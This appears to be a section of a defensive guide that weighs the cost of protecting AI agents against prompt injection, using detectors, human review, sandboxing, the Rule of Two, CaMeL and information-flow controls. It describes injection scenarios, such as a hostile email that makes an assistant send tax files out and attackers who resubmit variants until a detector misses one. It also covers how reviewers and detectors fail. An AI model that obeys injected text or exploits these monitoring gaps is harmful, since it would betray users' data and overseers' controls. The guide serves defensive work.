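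Combining filters raises the catch rate but can be expensive. Together, all the filters in the study flagged 32 of the 51 hostile reports, compared with 24 for o4-mini alone. The GPT-4.1-mini prompt, one of these filters, flagged 34 of 100 genuine reports, so the combination must flag at least that many. If each alert costs $5 and one report in 1,000 is hostile, each extra attack caught would cost at least about $9,900. A better choice of filters might reduce this cost.

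The project's own tests are a much cheaper addition because they run on every patch anyway. They caught 12 of the 51 hostile patches, but o4-mini or Copilot had already caught nine of those, so adding the tests raised the total caught only from 35 to 38.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one figure in the email example at a time. The last column assumes that people reading everything catch every attack.

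| Change | Daily cost of detector and alerts | Detector beats no check if an attack costs more than | Full review beats detector if an attack costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,340 | $293 | $48,800 |
| Detector costs $0.03 per message | $5,040 | $630 | $47,500 |
| Alert costs $20 | $8,460 | $1,060 | $45,800 |
| False-alarm rate 4% | $20,300 | $2,540 | $39,800 |
| Miss rate 80% | $2,310 | $1,155 | $12,200 |
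| Reading costs $0.10 per message | $2,340 | $293 | $3,830 |
| 0.8 attacks a day | $2,303 | $3,600 | $611,000 |
| 1,000 attacks a day | $6,280 | $8 | $470 |

The detector's price has little effect on the total cost, because most of that cost comes from handling alerts. Anthropic stopped charging for its classifier's tokens on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, but a free detector would save only $300 a day here.

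An alert can cost much more or less than $5. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that false alarms interrupt legitimate work and reduce users' trust in the safeguard. If a held message delays a customer's order, the delay may cost more than the five minutes spent investigating. But if an alert led only to a 10-cent retry by the agent, the detector's total cost would fall to about $340 a day.

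A high false-alarm rate can make automated detection more expensive than manual review. In the example, handling an alert costs five times as much as reading a message, so a detector that flags more than about one message in five costs more than reading them all.

Some detectors do flag that many. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them on tool outputs, the records and confirmations that an agent receives from its tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without a language model or any injected text, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of the tool outputs from AgentDojo. At the 30.1% rate, handling the alerts in the worked example would cost about $150,000 a day.

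If the application drops flagged outputs or stops the task, each false alarm can also make the user's task fail. ProtectAI v2 flagged at least one harmless output in 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks. An operator that measures false alarms per item should therefore also count the tasks they affect.

Subject matter also affects the number of false alarms. Shire and Kim selected harmless prompts with security-related content from public collections, and their best detector wrongly flagged about 31% of them. If 1,000 of the 100,000 daily messages were like these, the detector would raise about 310 false alarms on them, which would add almost $1,600 a day to the total cost. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so the 31% isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic.

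Training the detector on harmless examples written to resemble attacks cut the false-alarm rate on similar examples from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on prompts from public collections stayed at 31%. A developer that tests a detector only on examples like those it wrote for training could therefore report a false-alarm rate far below what customers will see.

### Prevalence, loss and attackers who adapt

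Within weeks, operators can measure a detector's price, its false-alarm rate on their own traffic and the time it takes to review an alert. The prevalence of attacks, the loss per attack and the miss rate against adaptive attacks are much harder to measure, and they can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

The row with 0.8 attacks a day uses the prevalence that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web. This is a lower bound. It may leave out obfuscated and non-English injections, according to trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026).

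The attack rate also changes over time. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google found 32% more malicious injections on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the ten attacks a day in the example would grow to about 30 in a year, and the break-even loss for full review would fall from $48,800 to about $16,300.

Measuring prevalence directly is expensive when attacks are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one message in 10,000 is an attack, an operator must have people read about 30,000 messages without finding one. That costs $30,000 at $1 a message, and the result is valid only if the readers would have noticed an attack. Before paying for this, the operator should consider whether any plausible prevalence would change its decision. If an attack could never cost more than $100, for instance, the operator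 would choose no check whether it faced one attack a day or ten.

Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies are reluctant to share what security failures cost them. To estimate the loss per attack, they suggest using industry surveys for a rough range, then working through the consequences for one's own organisation. Their list of costs includes restoring the system and any mistakes it makes under an intruder's influence.

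The average loss per attack can depend on rare events. If 999 attacks in 1,000 do nothing and one costs $10 million, the average loss is $10,000, but an operator that had seen 100 attacks would probably have recorded no loss. A company that couldn't survive a $10 million loss may reasonably spend more on prevention than the amount the formula gives, because the formula uses only averages.

**Adaptive miss rate.** Published miss rates can vary enormously between benchmarks, even before attackers adapt. Liu set each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms. At that setting, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, where instructions are planted in emails, tables and code, but 2.1% on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. In the email example, handling its alerts would cost about $530 per attack caught at the BIPIA rate and about $23,800 at the AgentDojo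 rate.

Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on AgentDojo, caught 82.2% of attacks there but only 37.7% on BIPIA. Liu used fixed attacks and treats these catch rates as upper limits.

Developers can improve a detector after testing it. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, added artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions and shared the ones that got past auto mode's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic had never seen.

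Persistent attackers can multiply the expected loss several times. Suppose the ten attacks a day come from ten people, each of whom sends up to ten versions until one gets through. If the detector has an independent 20% chance of missing each version, about nine of the ten people succeed, compared with two if each sends only one version. At $10,000 per success, the expected daily loss rises from $20,000 to about $89,000.

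## Deciding what people review, what machines review and what the system forbids

People and detectors both miss attacks, so an operator can also limit what a successful injection can do. This lowers L, the average loss from a missed attack, in the formula for total cost. The detector in the email example misses two attacks a day, which cost $20,000 if L is $10,000. Halving its miss rate would save $10,000 a day. If the operator instead allowed the assistant to write only to approved contacts, and this cut L to $500, the same two missed attacks would cost $1,000 a day, a saving of $19,000.

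### Sandboxing and least privilege

A sandbox limits what a program can read, change and contact. The operating system or the network enforces the limits, so they still apply after an injection has misled the model. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company sandboxes Codex for its own staff. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set these requirements, and users can't override them.

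McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that most agent software now includes some kind of sandbox, but that users often have to switch it on. He also warns that agents have escaped from sandboxes, and that a sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately needs. For example, an email assistant in a perfect sandbox can still send email.

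Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete messages. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

McKerchar recommends keeping passwords and keys away from the agent. A separate program can hold the key and add it to the agent's requests, but a hijacked agent could address a request to the attacker's server, and the program would send the key there. In a stricter design, the agent only picks from a fixed list of operations, such as "list the firewall rules", and the program writes the request. This design requires someone to define every operation in advance, and the agent can no longer improvise. McKerchar suggests starting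 with the three to five most sensitive systems.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a short test for deciding which access to remove. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

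An email assistant that reads mail from untrusted senders, has access to private data and can send messages to anyone can read a hostile message, find the user's tax documents and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of these three properties prevents this attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires human approval or another reliable form of validation.

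The rule is easy to apply but crude. For example, an attacker can take over a trusted sender's account. Meta says that the rule addresses only the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. A recruiter's assistant that reads CVs but can't send or change anything satisfies the rule, but a hidden line in a CV can still bias its advice.

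Most people want an email assistant with all three properties. Under the Rule of Two, such an assistant usually needs approval prompts, unless the software can stop hostile text from controlling the assistant's actions.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, tries to do this with two models and an interpreter, which is a program that runs code. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

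1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the emails. It writes a short Python program for the whole task.
2. The interpreter runs the program. If a step requires understanding an email, a second model reads it. This "quarantined" model has no tools.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a security policy.

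If a user asks for a summary of unread mail, the program fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. A hostile email can distort the summary, but it can't make the agent forward documents, because the program contains no step for sending anything.

An attacker can still have some influence over the agent. If the user asks the agent to reply to urgent messages, an attacker can trigger a reply by making a message look urgent. If the user asks it to send a report to an address given in an email, the address is untrusted, and the policy has to block the message, allow it or leave the decision to the user.

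### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in tests, but the agent completes fewer tasks. The table shows results on ordinary AgentDojo tasks, with no attack present, and the attack success rate when attacks were added:

| Test | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success rate with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| 15 open-weight models, mostly small | 59.4% | 24.9% | 0.14% |
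| *SecureClaw* | | 29.9% | 0% |
| *AgentSys* | | 30.0% | 0% |

The GPT-4o figures come from Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the 29-point gap is the difference between CaMeL's published figure and the result of their own, separate test of an undefended agent. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

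*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested the 15 open-weight models. CaMeL used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent, and 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. The last two rows come from *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026).

All four papers promote a competing defence, so the researchers had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as possible. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extend CaMeL, found smaller losses on a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

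Stronger models probably lose less because CaMeL depends on good planning. The planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs to know the format of every tool's output in advance. When Xu and colleagues tested 15 models on producing a working program, eight had failure rates above 15%, and one failed in 68% of runs.

The failed tasks can cost more than the tokens. At $1 per million tokens, the extra 65,700 tokens per task cost about 7 cents. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 tasks a day, CaMeL causes 134 more of them to fail, and each failure takes up five minutes of an employee's time, worth $5. The failures cost $670 a day and the extra tokens $66, so CaMeL has to prevent losses of about $740 a day to pay for itself. Agents that operate a computer through its screen can need more expensive checks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), running 17 tasks with CaMeL,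 with up to five attempts each, cost $5.40, or $18.37 with an additional check on what the screen showed.

The benefit is also harder to see with strong models. In the AgentDojo-based test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without it. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker might have done better.

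CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. If one agent copies text from an email into its instructions to another, the second agent treats that text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data separately. No attacks then succeeded, but the share of tasks completed on the professional benchmark fell by a further 3.2 points.

CapLite, the alternative that Xu and colleagues propose, needs far fewer tokens. It used 17,100 per task, fewer than the undefended agent. Before the agent reads any outside text, a planning model commits to every action that changes something. Ordinary code then checks that the user's request states each recipient, amount or other target. CapLite stopped all 13,935 attacks but completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, partly because a small model has to plan the actions in advance. It also doesn't restrict the wording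 of messages, so an injection can still put false information into an email to the right person.

### Deployments in 2026

McKerchar reports that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL when he wrote in 2026. Microsoft has released a related approach, information-flow control, but only as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the version for Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, also has experimental support that doesn't yet cover all tools (Microsoft, *Information-flow control*).

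In Microsoft's system, each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may see it. Anything the agent produces from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. The model can't change the labels, even if a prompt injection fools it. Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels with that tool's policy and allows the action, blocks it or asks a person.

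The system depends on developers labelling their data correctly. If they forget to label a tool, its results count as trusted and public. The labels can also be too strict. Once an untrusted email enters the agent's context, everything the agent does for the rest of the run normally counts as untrusted. An email assistant reads untrusted text in almost every session, so asking the user to approve every message sent in an untrusted context would bring back the approval prompts. Microsoft is considering narrower labels, and it recommends ordinary tool calling for agents whose worst failure is a wrong answer.

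### Should a filter ever be the only barrier?

Microsoft argues that "security can't depend solely on probabilistic mitigations", such as a classifier or a well-trained model. Its rule of thumb is that an attacker with a prompt injection can make the agent do anything a user could ask it to do. If a detector misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who adapts can look for the ones it misses.

Human approval is open to the same objection, because reviewers also catch dangerous commands only some of the time. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands they saw. Only a limit enforced outside the model avoids relying on someone's judgement when a command comes up, but someone still has to configure it correctly.

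The main objection to strict limits is that they remove functions people wanted. McKerchar says that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too restricted to be useful, and the tasks that agents could no longer complete under CaMeL support his point. A filter can preserve more of the agent's usefulness. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a language model remove suspicious instructions from tool results before the agent read them. With GPT-4o, this stopped every AgentDojo attack and let the agent complete 74.1% of ordinary tasks, about 20 percentage points more than CaMeL's published result. However, Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the benchmark's attacks weak, so stopping them all doesn't show that a filter is enough.

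An operator can apply the two arguments to different actions. A filter shouldn't be the only safeguard on an action that could ruin the company, but a strict limit will probably cost more than it saves if the worst outcome is a badly worded calendar entry.

### A procedure for routing actions

Commercial agents often force users to choose between frequent approval prompts and an automated reviewer they can't see into or control, according to Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, who examined five of them. An operator can avoid both extremes by sorting actions before the agent runs:

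1. Forbid everything the task doesn't need, using permissions, a sandbox or other code outside the model.
2. Let an action run without a check if it is harmless and easy to reverse.
3. Send the remaining actions to an automated detector.
4. Have a person approve the few actions that are irreversible or could be very costly, even if the detector sees nothing wrong.

Forbidding actions comes first because a forbidden action needs no detector or reviewer. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 Codex actions, the sandbox alone handled 9,280. OpenAI uses much the same order for its own coding agents. Its rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox, and an automatic reviewer checks requests that cross the sandbox's boundary.

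An action is reversible only if somebody will notice a mistake in time to undo it. An edit to a project file is usually reversible, but an edit to a file that controls a live server may not be. Sending a message isn't reversible unless the mail system holds it for a few minutes first.

For the fourth step, the operator can work out a break-even loss for each type of action. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, reviewers catch half of the attacks and each review costs $1, a person should review the action when an attack could cost more than $20,000. The operator can lower that figure for types of action that attackers are more likely to target.

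*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes tiers of control that become stricter or looser as risk changes, so an action needn't stay in one category. For example, an agent that has just read a message from an unknown sender might need approval for an action it could otherwise take alone.

### Setting a daily review limit

A daily limit prevents people from handling more requests by reading each one less carefully. The operator can start with the time available:

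daily limit = reviewers' minutes per day × 0.8 ÷ minutes per review

The factor of 0.8 leaves time for busy days and difficult cases. With it, two people who each spend an hour a day on reviews, at two minutes per request, can handle 48 requests a day. The operator should test their attention with fake dangerous requests. If the catch rate drops after each person's twentieth request, the limit should be 40 a day.

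When the reviewers reach the limit, requests to take irreversible actions should wait until the next day or go to another trained reviewer. They should never go through automatically, because an attacker could then get past the reviewers by flooding the queue. Meanwhile, the agent can continue work that needs no approval, such as saving a draft. Reviewers should first handle the requests that could cause the largest losses. A cap per sender or user stops one person from using up the limit.

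If the team reaches its limit several days in a row, the operator should find out which actions cause the most review requests. The operator may be able to remove a permission that few people need or write a narrow rule for a common harmless case. Otherwise it has to pay for more reviewers or accept longer delays.

### The procedure applied to an email assistant

| Action | What code forbids | Who checks it |
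|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising | Opening links, loading remote images, changing settings | A detector scans incoming mail |
| Drafting a reply | Sending the draft | The user reads it |
| Sending to a known contact | Recipients that the user neither named nor saved earlier | A detector |
| Sending an attachment to a stranger | Sending protected files, such as tax records | A detector, then a person |

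**Reading** needs no approval, since asking the user to approve each of 200 emails would defeat the purpose of a summary. But the assistant has private data and untrusted text in the same session, so under the Rule of Two it must not be able to communicate externally without a further check. External communication includes opening links and loading images, because a web address can carry stolen data to the attacker's server.

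A draft is easy to delete, so the assistant can write one without approval. An injection could still change a bank account number in it, and the user may not notice. A detector can highlight any such details that came from an email rather than from the user.

The definition of "known contact" matters because, if the assistant can add people to the address book, an injection could make it add the attacker and then write to them. CapLite's rule is safer because it requires the recipient to appear in the user's request. An operator could also accept contacts that the user saved before the session, but an injection could then make the assistant pick the wrong one.

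Even the intended recipient of a message may not be allowed to see everything in it. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. The agent has read both emails, so its reply to Marco may contain Priya's figures. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's, so Microsoft's system treats a reply based on both as readable only by Alex and won't let the agent send it to Marco on its own. A detector that looks only for hostile instructions would miss this kind of leak because no attacker is involved.

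A person should review any email that sends an attachment to a stranger, even if the detector approves it. The review prompt should show the user's original request, the recipient and where the file's contents came from, as in the redesigned prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. If the user did not name the recipient, the prompt should also show which email supplied the address.

Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 messages a day, ten of which carry attachments to strangers, and the detector flags 0.4% of the other 990. People then review those ten and about four flagged messages. At two minutes each, the 14 reviews take 28 minutes and cost about $29 at the median US security analyst's wage. Reviewing all 1,000 messages would take 33 hours and cost about $2,070.

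### Reasons to keep people that cost figures leave out

A company needs somebody who can answer for a payment or a leaked file. If it assigns each kind of risky action to a named person, that person has a reason to question bad rules and the authority to change them. But it is only fair to hold reviewers responsible if they have enough time and information to refuse an action, because otherwise they take the blame for decisions that the software effectively made.

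People can also correct a detector because they have context it lacks. If it keeps blocking invoices from a genuine customer, someone has to recognise the mistake and change the policy. Reviewers' decisions, once checked, can serve as test examples for the detector's next version.

The law also requires some operators to provide human oversight. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the EU AI Act requires that people be able to monitor a system for anomalies, guard against trusting it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. These duties, set out in Article 14, apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many recruitment tools. An ordinary email assistant would usually not be classed as high-risk. Article 14 requires effective oversight in proportion to the risk, but does not generally require a person to approve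 every action.

A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Older guides may give August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems.

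Appointing a reviewer does not guarantee effective oversight. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation weakens the skills and attention needed to supervise it. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. People who use agents also have to supervise them while doing their own work.

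The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation or from early studies of language models. It doesn't show how quickly a person checking emails would lose the ability to spot an attack. But the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which is consistent with the paper's argument. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and giving them practice in the underlying work. Employers should include those hours in the cost of review.

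### Signs that the arrangement is failing

| Sign | What to measure | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in seconds | Median decision time, compared with the time needed to read a prompt | Test reviewers with fake dangerous requests, then reduce the number of prompts |
| Growing queues | Age of the oldest request, and weekly arrivals minus decisions | Remove permissions that generate many requests, or add reviewers |
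| Users disabling checks | Share of sessions without checks, and number of broad allow-rules | Find out which prompts users are avoiding and lock the essential checks |
| Alerts nobody reads | Share of alerts still unopened after a day | Raise the threshold, or block the action automatically |

Agent logs can supply most of these figures. Codex can record user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests. OpenAI uses the logs to see how often its network sandbox blocks an action or prompts for approval. An operator should record its own baseline in the first few weeks, while reviewers are still paying attention, and compare later results with it.

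The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took at least 16 seconds over a typical request, so reviewers who take three seconds over similar prompts probably aren't reading them. Some requests take only a moment to understand, so a fast approval isn't always careless. A stable queue can be misleading, because reviewers can keep up by approving everything.

Users who switch off a check may have a good reason. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permissions policy, and users could not grant approval in advance. If an operator blocks every way around such prompts without reducing their number, users may just approve them faster. The operator should prevent users from switching off checks on irreversible actions and let them relax the rest.

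Unread alerts are the easiest of these problems to miss, because the detector still reports attacks and its measured catch rate doesn't change. If nobody opens an alert before the agent acts, the operator has paid for detection without preventing the loss.
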